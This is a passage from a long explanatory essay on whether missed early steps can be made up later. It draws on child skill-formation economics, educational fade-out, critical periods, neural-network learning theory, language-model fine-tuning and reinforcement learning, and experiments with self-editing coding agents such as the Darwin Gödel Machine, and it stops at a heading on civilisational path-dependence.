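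If this is right, a missed lesson lowers both the child's skill and the return on later lessons. Cunha, Heckman and Lochner (2006), in *Interpreting the Evidence on Life Cycle Skill Formation*, conclude that it is difficult and very costly to make up for poor early investment. They add that early investment is unproductive unless later investment follows it.

With only two stages, Cunha and Heckman's equation for adult skill, S, is:

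S = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here E is early investment, L is late investment and γ is the weight on the early stage. ρ (rho) measures how easily early and late investment can replace each other. If ρ is 1, late investment is a perfect substitute for early investment. As ρ falls toward negative infinity, adult skill comes to depend only on the smaller of the two.

Suppose the stages have equal weight, and a child who gets 1 unit of investment in each ends up with a skill of 1. A second child gets less in the early stage. The table shows how much late investment the second child needs to reach the same skill.

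| ρ | After 0.8 units early | After 0.5 units early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 1.33 | No amount is enough |
| Approaching −∞ | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

When ρ is −1, a child who missed a fifth of the early investment can make it up with a third more later. A child who missed half can get close to a skill of 1 but never reach it, however much later investment they receive. So in this case, whether a child can fully catch up depends on how much they missed.

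Cunha and Heckman point out that catching up can be possible but cost more than it is worth. However, waiting can also be cheaper. If ρ is 1 and money saved until the late stage earns 50% interest, spending it late is better unless γ is above 0.6. A lesson can therefore be somewhat more effective early and still be worth postponing.

Their estimates suggest that late investment makes up for missed early investment less well in cognitive skills than in other skills, such as patience and self-control. Parents' investment helped cognitive skills most in the early stages and the other skills most in later ones. A teenager who is behind in both cognitive skills and self-control may therefore have a better chance of catching up in self-control.

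### A test in Chinese villages

*Dynamic Complementarity* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested the theory with data from China REACH, a programme for more than 1,500 young children in 111 villages in a poor county of Gansu province. The organisers paired similar villages and randomly chose one of each pair to receive the programme. In those villages, a trained visitor spent an hour a week with each family, teaching the caregiver activities suited to the child's age. The programme also assessed the children's skills every week.

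Children were between six and twenty-five months old when the programme began, and all children of the same age got the same lessons. A child who joined at two had therefore missed the earlier lessons given to a child who joined at one, but from then on both got the same lessons at the same ages. The researchers could compare how quickly the two learned.

Children of low and normal ability learned faster when they started a stage with more skill, as dynamic complementarity implies. High-ability children showed no such effect, because they could generally do the tasks at the start of each level. Earlier lessons also helped low-ability children partly catch up with the others. Skipping lessons therefore slowed some children down, but the programme followed them for only about three years, which is too short to show whether the late starters would still be behind at age ten.

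Agostinelli and Wiswall, in *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, found nearly the opposite in American data. They estimate that parents' investment at ages five and six helped children with lower existing skills substantially more. For those children, missing an earlier lesson would make the next one more valuable. Heckman and colleagues mention other evidence that existing skill lowers the return on investment at early ages and raises it later. But age alone can't explain why the two studies differ, because the Chinese children were younger. The studies also measured skill differently. In the Chinese study, Heckman and colleagues looked at progress on specific tasks because they doubt that test scores measure the same thing at different ages.

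### Why early gains fade

Children who took a good preschool programme start with a lead over other children, but on most tests that lead shrinks over time, which education researchers call fade-out. If early lessons made later ones more effective, the lead should grow each year.

*Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading progress, cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. One covered a broad range of programmes and found that about 45% of an initial gain in cognitive skills remained after six to twelve months, and 18% after one to two years. The other found that reading programmes raised scores by 0.37 standard deviations at first, and that the gain was 0.22 on average eleven months later. A gain of 0.37 would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and one of 0.22 to about the 59th.

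Fade-out is good news for a child who missed the programme only if the gap closed because that child caught up. Suppose children who took a reading programme score 60 at the end of it and other children score 50. If both groups score 50 a year later, the first group has forgotten what it learned, and the second group still hasn't made up the missed lesson. If both groups score 90, ordinary schooling has taught the second group what it missed. The gap is zero in both cases, so researchers have to look at the scores themselves to tell which happened.

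Education Next's *Why Do Most Education Interventions Fade Out Over Time?* describes a common view that the children who took a programme forget nothing and the others catch up. It calls this account misleading when people use it to present fade-out as a success. If researchers assign children to a programme at random, the children left out show what would have happened without it. When the two groups end up level, the programme has had no lasting effect on scores, even if nobody forgot anything. This is a fair objection to calling the programme a success, but the catching up is still useful evidence about whether a child who missed it can make up the loss later.

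Catching up may also depend on extra help. In *On the Mechanisms of Intervention Effect Fade-Out*, Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) reviewed programmes for students at risk of falling behind. One possible mechanism is that a programme changes how much parents and schools invest in the children who took it. For example, a teacher might spend less time with them and more with the children who missed it. The gap would then close, but the test scores wouldn't show this shift in the teacher's time. They conclude that researchers still need to separate the mechanisms, because each has different implications for what a programme is worth.

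Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, looked at gains six to twelve months after programmes ended. They didn't find that gains in vocabulary lasted longer than gains in skills with an end point, such as knowing the letters of the alphabet. In some of their analyses, gains in the skills with an end point lasted slightly longer. The opposite result was plausible because the other children might catch up mainly on skills that every school teaches and that have an end point, which vocabulary doesn't.

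A test can also miss a lasting effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Makes Educational Interventions Stick?* describes a remedial course in Florida whose measured impact faded, but whose students were later more likely to enter and finish college. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* reports that vocabulary and early reading gains from the preschool programme REDI faded once children started school, while social and emotional gains lasted until the end of elementary school. A child who missed REDI might have caught up in reading but still missed the social and emotional gains, which a reading test doesn't measure.

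According to the same paper, recent preschool trials often show smaller benefits when many of the comparison children attend another preschool. Those trials measure the loss from missing one programme when a substitute is available, and the loss from having no preschool at all may be much larger.

### Harder later or impossible later

Cunha and Heckman call a stage of childhood a sensitive period for a skill if the same investment is more productive then than at another stage. A lesson missed during a sensitive period is harder to make up later. If the investment works only at that stage, they call it a critical period, and a lesson missed then can't be made up.

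One of their examples is learning a second language. On average, people who start before the age of twelve speak it without an accent. Someone who starts at thirty can still become fluent but may never lose the accent, because starting late makes that part of the skill very hard to acquire.

Cochlear implants give a better measure of the effect of starting late, because they mark the date when a deaf child begins to hear speech. In *Spoken Language Development in Children Following Cochlear Implantation*, Niparko and colleagues (2010) followed 188 American children, all implanted before the age of five, for three years after they got their implants. Their comprehension scores rose by an average of 10.4 points a year, and by about 1.1 points a year more for each year earlier a child got the implant. Within this age range, waiting slowed the children's learning but didn't prevent it. Doctors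 didn't choose the ages at random, so some of the difference may come from the families who sought treatment early.

Evidence from severe deprivation is harder to interpret. Cunha and Heckman cite a study of Romanian orphans, which found that the later children were adopted, the lower their cognitive performance at age six. But at six, a child adopted at age three had spent only three years in a family, while one adopted at six months had spent more than five. The child adopted later may have missed a sensitive period, or may only have needed more time. Testing both children again after each had spent ten years in a family would help separate these explanations.

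Claims that a lesson cannot be learned later also need checking against people who tried. Cunha and Heckman write that a child born with a cataract will be blind unless a surgeon removes it within the first year. Project Prakash, which arranges eye surgery for children in India, has since treated patients born with cataracts who were well past that age. Some gained useful, though not normal, sight.

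### A theorem about missing steps

Researchers can't withhold early lessons from a child to see what happens, but they can do this to a neural network and sometimes calculate the result. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, studied networks that learn a formula from examples. Each example is a list of d numbers, each randomly +1 or −1, together with the formula's answer. The answer depends on only a few of the numbers, and the network has to discover which. It learns by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to reduce its error on the latest examples.

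They compared two formulas:

y = x₁x₂x₃

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The longer formula is easier to learn because its early terms give clues to the later ones. The table shows the average answer when some numbers are known and the rest vary at random.

| Known numbers | Average of x₁x₂x₃ | Average of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 | 0 | 2 |
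| All three are 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the longer formula, x₁ affects the average answer by itself, so the network can find it first. Using x₂ doesn't help until the network has found x₁, but then x₂ raises the average from 1 to 2. The same happens with x₃, so the network learns the formula one term at a time. In the shorter formula, using only one or two of the numbers doesn't help, so the network has to find all three together.

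Abbe and colleagues proved that this difference determines what a network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. A network can learn a formula from that many examples only if the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new number. Almost every formula that meets this condition is learnable. Rare exceptions include x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₄. That formula stays the same if x₁ swaps with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, so the network never learns to tell x₁ from x₂ or x₃ from x₄. The proof is for very wide networks with two layers of weights.

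No particular early term is essential. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃ also has the property, although it lacks x₁x₂. Likewise, no single reward was essential for the digital organisms to evolve EQU.

### What a bigger leap costs

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, worked out how much more training a network needs when steps are missing. They define a formula's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term adds, after putting the terms in the order that makes this number as small as possible. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 2, because its second term adds both x₂ and x₃. They conjecture that a formula with a leap of k takes roughly this many training steps:

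d^max(k − 1, 1)

The word "roughly" covers constant and logarithmic factors.

| Formula | Leap | Training grows roughly as | Increase when d goes from 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | 10 times |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d | Somewhat more than 10 times |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | About 100 times |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | About 1,000 times |

Removing x₁x₂ alone adds little to the training required, because a leap of 2 can still be learned quickly. Removing x₁ as well multiplies the training required by about d. How much a missing step slows learning therefore depends on whether the steps next to it are still there.

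Adding an intermediate term to a formula can also make it much faster to learn. A single product of six numbers takes about d⁵ steps to learn, but adding the product of the first three as a separate term reduces this to about d².

The network can still learn a formula with a large leap if it trains long enough, so the missing steps delay learning. But the delay can be so long that, in practice, the network never learns the formula. With 1,000 inputs, a leap of 4 takes about a million times as many training steps as a leap of 1, ignoring constant factors, so if the easier formula took an hour to learn, the harder one would take more than a century.

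Abbe and colleagues proved a version of their conjecture only for certain formulas, with inputs that follow a bell curve and a modified training procedure. They also ran an experiment with 100 inputs and a formula whose four terms introduce one, four, four and five new inputs. The network's error stayed flat for long periods and fell suddenly as it learned each term. Someone who stopped training during a flat period could easily have concluded that the network would learn nothing more.

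How hard it is to learn without the early terms also depends on the learning method. If the examples contain no errors, ordinary algebra can find which numbers are in a product such as x₁x₂x₃ from little more than d examples. The early terms matter because they provide the information gradient descent needs to start improving. A learner with another source of information, such as a teacher who names the three numbers, doesn't need the early terms.

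### When early training gets in the way

In the staircase results, early learning always helps. Experiments over the past decade have also found cases where it does harm.

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs, which they blurred at first to imitate a cataract. If they removed the blur early enough, the network recovered. If they left it for more than a few dozen passes through the data, the network stayed less accurate even after long training on clear photographs. Showing the photographs upside down at first did no lasting harm, so the type of early training mattered as well as its timing.

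Good data can cause a similar problem. Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks on half of a set of photographs and then on the whole set. These networks were less accurate on new photographs than networks trained on the whole set from scratch, even though both fitted the training photographs equally well. Ash and Adams remedied this by shrinking the network's weights towards zero and adding a little random noise before the second round of training.

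The harm can also build up over many lessons. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trained a network on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart. In one test, its accuracy fell from about 89% on an early task to about 77% on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a much simpler model. The tasks hadn't become harder, so the network had become worse at learning. Regularly resetting a few of its least useful units kept it able to learn.

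A developer can also start again with a fresh network, losing only the earlier training, while a person can't start over.

### Models that train for too long

Developers build a language model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. In fine-tuning, it learns something more specific, such as following instructions, from a smaller set of examples. Developers usually assume that a better pretrained model will also be better after fine-tuning.

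Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found an exception in OLMo-1B, a small model with about a billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies saved at different points during pretraining. The copy that had seen 3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) was better before fine-tuning than the copy that had seen 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, it was about 2% worse on several standard tests and up to 3% worse at following instructions. It then performed about as well as a copy that had seen only 1.5 trillion tokens.

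Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing sensitivity. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes it forget some of what it learned in pretraining, and the same change does more damage to a model that was pretrained for longer. Suppose extra pretraining lowers a model's error from 3.5 to 3.4 but raises the error that fine-tuning adds from 0.1 to 0.3. The final error then rises from 3.6 to 3.7. They found this pattern in models of 15 to 90 million parameters, including when they added random noise to the weights instead of fine-tuning them.

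The effect may be limited to certain conditions. A version of OLMo with 7 billion parameters showed no sign of it when trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues don't know whether it would appear with more training.

### Is the length of training to blame?

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) think that the length of pretraining is not the whole cause. As pretraining goes on, developers usually lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights. Rofin and colleagues argue that this makes models sharper, meaning that a small change to the weights raises the error more.

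In two models trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In one of them, SmolLM3, the amount the model forgot in fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is partly correlational and comes mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The small-model experiments by Springer and colleagues don't fully separate the effect of training length from the effect of time spent at low learning rates. The learning rate fell to zero in every run, and sensitivity still rose with the number of tokens, but a longer run with that schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates.

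Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for the damage:

forgetting ≈ ½κD²

Here D is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ (kappa) is how sharply the error curves upwards in that direction. Halving the distance cuts forgetting to a quarter, while halving the curvature halves it. A developer can therefore reduce forgetting by fine-tuning more gently, which may also limit what the model learns, or by pretraining the model in a way that lowers the curvature.

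Watts and colleagues tried the second approach with a training method that favors weights where small changes do little harm. For a model of 60 million parameters, fine-tuning on computer code raised the error on general text by 0.1 instead of 0.5. They then applied the method to a billion-parameter OLMo model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Training it this way on another 50 billion tokens, or 1.25% as many, reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% compared with the usual recipe.

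The small models that did better after fine-tuning were often no better before it, and some were worse. In one test, gradually lowering the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best pretrained model, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best results after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small. When nine pretrained models were each fine-tuned on six sets of reasoning problems, those with higher weight decay did better, and the best pretrained model was not always the best afterwards.

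A developer who picks the model with the best score at the end of pretraining can therefore make the same mistake as someone who bet on the fitter bacteria at generation 500. The developer's mistake is easier to correct, because a developer who saved earlier copies of the model can go back to the one trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and lose only the extra training.

### Spending variety on early gains

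After fine-tuning, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model writes several answers to a mathematics problem, a program checks them, and training makes answers like the correct ones more likely. This can raise accuracy quickly, but it may also make the model rely on a few methods.

*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measured how much a model's correct answers differ from one another before and after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. One measure of variety fell 35% on school-level word problems, from 0.59 to 0.38, and about 8% on olympiad problems, from 0.48 to 0.44. The results depend on how variety is measured. On the word problems, another training method in the comparison scored lower than GRPO on one measure and about six times as high on another.

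Lost variety can hold back later training because the model learns only from answers that it writes. Suppose a model uses method A for 90% of its answers and method B for 10%, and training then reduces B to 0.1% because A is slightly more reliable on the current problems. If later problems need B, the chance that a batch of eight answers includes it has fallen from 57% to 0.8%. The model would need about seventy times as many batches to get the same number that include B.

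A related problem is that these methods learn by comparing the answers in a batch. If all the answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them, however different the reasoning was (*Reasoning Arena*, 2026). With eight answers per batch, all eight are wrong in 43% of batches if the model solves the problem 10% of the time, and in 92% if it solves it 1% of the time. *Reasoning Arena* proposes comparing the reasoning in such batches so that the model can still learn from them.

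Other researchers try to preserve variety by training the model again on answers from earlier in the process. *DyJR* (2026) tests such a method on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using problems in mathematics, database queries and programming. Most of its secondary comparisons rest on a single training run, so small differences between methods could be due to chance. The paper also notes that its measures are only indirect evidence that a model can still learn.

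A developer who still has the model from before reinforcement learning can retrain it with more attention to variety. Someone who has only the finished model would have to reintroduce the missing methods, for example by training it on answers from people or other models.

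## Programs that rewrite themselves: does an early gain predict later ones?

Saved copies are also useful to an AI program that edits its own code. Such a program usually combines a language model with ordinary code that gives the model its instructions and tools. The model typically stays fixed while the program rewrites the code around it. The program proposes an edit, makes it, tests the new version on a set of tasks, keeps or discards that version, and starts again.

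Before today's language models existed, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite would help. Nobody can prove this for most edits to a real AI system, so newer programs rely on test scores. A score measures how well a version does its task now, but a version that does better now can have worse descendants, as happened in the bacteria that Woods and colleagues studied.

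### An archive of earlier versions

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one simple program that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an existing version of the program, which edits its own code to produce a child. The system discards children that don't run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to an archive, even if they score lower than their parents.

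After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests whether a program can make requested changes to existing software. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same language model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the edits throughout.

Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, gives the rule for picking the next version to edit. Each version has a weight of

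1 / [(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × (1 + c)]

where s is its score, from 0 to 1, and c is the number of working children it already has. A version with twice the weight is twice as likely to be next.

| Version's score | Weight with no children | With four children | With nine children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.047 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| 40% | 0.269 | 0.054 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.050 |

A version that scores 20% and has no children is about as likely to be picked next as one that scores 50% and has nine. No version has a weight of zero, so a weak one can still become an ancestor of the best one. Zhang and colleagues wanted the archive to keep such versions as stepping stones, which may lead to improvements long after the system finds them.

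The archive can save an edit that helps only in combination with a later one. Suppose a version scores 40%, an edit produces a child that scores 37%, and a second edit that relies on the first would raise the score to 50%. A program that keeps only improvements would discard the first edit and could not reach 50% by this route. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the 37% child has a selection weight of 0.21. If its parent now has five working children, the parent's weight is 0.045, so the system is nearly five times as likely to pick the child next as the parent.

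The archive can also preserve an edit that scored low by chance. Full tests take a lot of computation, so the system first tries each new version on ten tasks. A version that can solve 40% of such tasks will solve two or fewer of the ten about 17% of the time. When that happens, the version stays in the archive with a low score, and the system may still return to it.

### Returning to old versions or rejecting bad ones

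When Zhang and colleagues ran the system without an archive, its score on SWE-bench never rose above about 23%. Without the archive, the system always edited its latest working version, even if that version was worse than its parent. This meant it could neither return to an old version nor reject a harmful edit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping old versions.

Rejecting harmful edits can produce large gains by itself. Suppose a program starts at 20, and each edit is equally likely to raise or lower its score by 5 points. If it keeps every edit, its average score after ten edits is still 20. If it keeps only the edits that help, the average is 45. It doesn't need an archive to do this, because it never returns to a discarded version.

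He found that selection of this kind could account for the SWE-bench results. In the main run, a typical edit fixed about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. He simulated runs in which edits had no effect on average but varied as much as the real ones.

| Design | Highest score in the real run | Median highest score in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, each version edits itself | 50% | 51% |
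| Archive, the original version does all the editing | 39% | 44% |
| No archive | 23% | 24% |

The simulation took its settings from the same runs, so it shows only that selection would have been enough to produce these scores. Simulated scores also varied widely by chance, with nine-tenths of runs reaching between 37% and 65% when versions edited themselves, and between 31% and 59% when the original version did the editing. The public logs contain one SWE-bench run of each design, so the gap between 50% and 39% could easily be due to chance. The gap between runs with and without an archive is much less likely to be due to chance, because the simulated runs without an archive stayed between 23% and 27%.

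Researchers could measure the benefit of being able to go back to earlier versions by comparing a program that keeps an archive with one that keeps only its best version. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent, another 2025 system, has its best version so far do the next round of editing. But it also divides the editing among several specialised sub-programs, so comparing its scores with the Darwin Gödel Machine's wouldn't isolate the effect of the archive.

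### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours high-scoring versions, on the assumption that a better coding program is also better at editing its own code. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, judges a version by its clade, meaning the version and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the idea to the biologist Julian Huxley's use of the term "clade".

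Suppose a program has tested two families of three versions each:

| | Own score | Children's scores | Average for the clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version P | 45% | 38% and 36% | 39.7% |
| Version Q | 38% | 43% and 44% | 41.7% |

P has the highest score of the six versions, so a program that chose by score would edit P next, while one that chose by clade would edit Q.

*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a proof by Wang and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, a program that knew the true value of their measure could do what Schmidhuber's machine does. A real program has to estimate the value from the descendants it has tested. A new version has none, so the program must make some attempts at building on an edit before it can use this measure to judge the edit's long-term worth. Estimates from small families can also be misleading. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main SWE-bench run,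 the effect of an edit had a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the average of two children would vary by about 5 points through chance, which is more than the difference between P's family and Q's.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measured newer models' current ability and speed of improvement separately. Each model played board games for 20 rounds, and between rounds it could revise the notes and tools it would use in later games. In the harder of two chess settings, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from near zero to 36.9%. The two gained about the same amount, so Fable 5's lead hardly changed.

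Sol's gains cost much less, however. Across chess, Go and Hex, it gained 298 points per $1,000 of learning cost before its progress levelled off, compared with 57 for Fable 5. Sol also started behind Claude Opus 4.8 and finished ahead of it. A model's first score was therefore a poor predictor of how efficiently it would improve. Efficiency also did not reliably carry over from one game to another. In the adventure game NetHack, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds.

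### Do better versions make better edits?

If gains compound, a better version of a program should also be better at rewriting itself. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, makes this the test of recursive self-improvement. Each successor must be able to make comparable further improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Progress can speed up without meeting this test, for example because more people and computers are working on the program.

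He found no sign that better versions made better edits in the main SWE-bench run. When one parent outscored another by 10 points, its edits raised the score by about 1.5 points less on average. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.5 points less to 0.2 points more, so any compounding was probably small. The gain from an edit also fell by an average of 2.1 points every ten generations.

Children inherited most of their parents' advantage. When two parents' scores differed by 10 points, their children's scores differed by about 6.5. An early gain therefore predicted a higher score later, but not larger gains. In the growth equation, this resembles a φ of 0 or less, although a score that can't exceed 100% is a crude measure of the level a program has reached.

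What self-editing did improve was the share of attempts that produced a working version. The figures for SWE-bench are:

| Who did the editing | First half of the run | Second half | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version edited itself | 43% | 55% | 49% |
| The original version edited every descendant | 42% | 23% | 33% |

The two designs performed equally well at first. As the descendants' code changed, the original version became less reliable at editing it, while the versions that edited themselves kept up. On Polyglot, the shares for the whole run were 75% and 23%. Someone who refused every update to the editing program would have lost almost nothing in the first half of the SWE-bench run but a lot in the second.

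In 80 attempts, a 49% success rate produces about 39 working versions, while a 33% rate produces about 26. More working versions mean more chances to find a good one. But this advantage can't keep growing, because a success rate that starts at 43% can rise only by a factor of about 2.3 before every attempt works.

The edits also showed little sign of the planning that separates engineering from evolution. In most rounds, the system picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random, and a language model reads the record of that failure and proposes a general improvement. Of 145 such edits, 12 fixed the task that had prompted them, compared with about 16 expected if the choice of task had made no difference. This doesn't show that the edits were useless, because an edit that removed a cause common to all the failures would also help the chosen task no more than the others.

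### Comparing improvers from the same starting point

A rising score can't by itself show that a program has become better at improving itself. Call the part of the program that proposes edits the improver. Suppose version A is harder to improve than version B, so that any improver would add 1 point to A's score and 8 to B's. In a single run, the original improver works on A, and an updated improver later works on B. The update made no difference, but an observer might conclude from the scores that it made the improver eight times as good.

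Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) use an example like this in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* to argue for a swap test, in which researchers give the earlier and later improvers the same starting version and the same budget, then compare the results.

MetaRSI passed such a test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, designed it to change a model's training data, its weights or the code around it. MetaRSI also revises its own policy for scheduling these changes. Chen and colleagues report that the original improver added 4.9 points to a copy of one released system, while the updated improver added 7.2 points to an identical copy. Without the update, the gain in that round would have been 2.3 points smaller. If that difference stayed the same for five rounds, it would add up to 11.5 points. One comparison can't show whether it would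 stay the same, grow or disappear as the system approached its limit.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the program can also edit the part of itself that proposes edits. This part is given the number of rounds remaining and can make changes meant to help several generations later. After improving on paper reviewing and robotics tasks, the program was also good at producing graders for mathematics olympiad solutions.

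Chen and colleagues, who reviewed work posted up to 17 October 2026, didn't count this as a swap test, because the part that solves tasks had moved to the new subject along with the improver. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November reports another experiment, in which nearly all of the benefit came from the improver. Zhang and colleagues still say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement. The language models and tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments. The Darwin Gödel Machine couldn't edit its archive or its rule for picking parents either, so neither system shows what would happen if a program could also change how it decides which edits to build on.

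Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 that claimed a better improver, only four ran a swap test with matched budgets, and the later improver clearly did better in three of those tests. Only 22% of the 90 studies reported independent tests of two or more complete reruns, and the share was 14% in a random sample that people checked after an AI assistant made the first pass.

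Without reruns or fresh test tasks, researchers can mistake luck for an early gain. Suppose a program tests its original version and 99 edits that make no real difference, and accepts an edit whenever it beats the best score so far. On average, it will accept about four edits. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the final version will seem about 5 points better than the original, even though rejecting all four edits would have lost nothing.

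### When a lesson from earlier tasks does harm

A real gain on the practice tasks may not carry over to new ones. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) let four self-improving systems practise on six sets of scientific tasks, then compared each of the 24 resulting versions with its original on 20 new tasks. Overall changes ranged from −3.3% to +2.6%, and half were negative. EvoScientist improved in all six cases, while SIA-H got worse in all six.

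Some losses came from rules that had seemed sensible during practice. Hyperagents' checks had exaggerated the accuracy of the statistical models it chose, so it stored a rule to submit the simplest model whenever several performed about equally well. One new task was to estimate carbon dioxide flows in 2018 from weather readings, using data from the three previous years. With so few years to check against, a historical average that ignored the weather seemed about as good as the best model. Two of the three runs submitted that average, and the third blended it with a model that used the weather. All three scored below every run of the original program, which had no such rule.

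The rule didn't permanently close off better answers, because a program that kept learning could delete it. But Xu and colleagues froze each system's memory before testing it, as a developer might before releasing a product, so Hyperagents couldn't correct the mistake. Hyperagents had also gone through only four rounds of editing, with one new version in each, so it had few chances to find a better rule.

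A lesson learned on one kind of task can also help on another. After practising on chemistry tasks, EvoScientist scored no higher on new chemistry tasks, but its physics score rose from 0.505 to 0.541. It had learned to check its models under conditions like those of the final test, which helped with two physics tasks. A program that kept only edits that improved its chemistry score might have rejected that lesson. The example is suggestive at best, because the physics gain was about twice its standard error, and chance alone would produce about three that large across the study's 96 comparisons of this kind.

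### What happens after a program rejects an edit

Rejecting an edit is often the right decision. In one of He's experiments, a small language model revised its own instructions after seeing a question it had answered incorrectly, along with the correct answer. About half of the 27 working revisions fixed that question, but only four raised the model's overall score, which fell by 19 points on average. When the instructions contained deliberately planted faulty rules, so that many failures had the same cause, 21 of 28 revisions raised the score. An early edit is more likely to be worth keeping if it removes a cause that many failures share.

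If a program wrongly rejects an edit, having an archive may mean that the mistake only delays the improvement. But the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive doesn't keep a good idea if its code failed to run.

The program may also come up with the same idea again. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures each led to a proposal to let the editing tool change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files. In another experiment, He gave a small model a faulty rule to round arithmetic answers to the nearest ten, then tried three improvement procedures. All three raised accuracy on new questions by 13 to 15 points by removing that rule. But as with multiple discovery in science, easy fixes are the most likely to turn up more than once. When the instructions contained no planted error, none of the three improved accuracy on average.

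Even an easy fix can come too late if the number of rounds is limited. Suppose a program has a 2% chance of proposing a particular edit in each round. If it rejects the edit with 80 rounds left, it has about an 80% chance of proposing it again before the end. With 20 rounds left, the chance is about 33%.

Removing the archive or the self-editing affects every edit in a run, so those experiments can't isolate the effect of missing one edit. Researchers could measure that effect directly by saving the program just before an early edit, applying the edit to half of a set of copies, and letting all of them continue with the same language model and budget. They would then test every copy on tasks that weren't used to choose edits. If the copies without the edit could still acquire it later, the experiment would measure the delay. If the researchers blocked that edit, they could see whether the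 program found a substitute, much as Lenski and colleagues did by withdrawing rewards from digital organisms. The researchers should choose some of the edits at random, because edits from the history of the best version would probably make early steps look more important than they usually are.

If real runs vary as much as He's simulations of the main design, the experiment would need about 45 runs with the edit and 45 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in the highest score. For a 10-point difference, about 12 of each would be enough.

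## When could a delay become permanent for civilisation?

A program that wrongly rejects an edit may find it again if enough rounds remain. Some people similarly think that the effects of present choices on civilisation "wash out", because so much else will happen over thousands of years that a skipped improvement can cause only a temporary delay. They usually make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent. They conclude that anyone who cares about the distant future should try to prevent extinction, and that trying to make a surviving civilisation better is mostly wasted effort.

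The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, extinction has only a 25% chance of leaving the region empty. In the other cases it changes who lives here, and calling that a loss means judging one civilisation to be better than another.

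These probabilities are guesses, and the argument doesn't prove that any effect lasts. But it makes it harder to believe that only extinction matters forever.

### What a lasting effect requires

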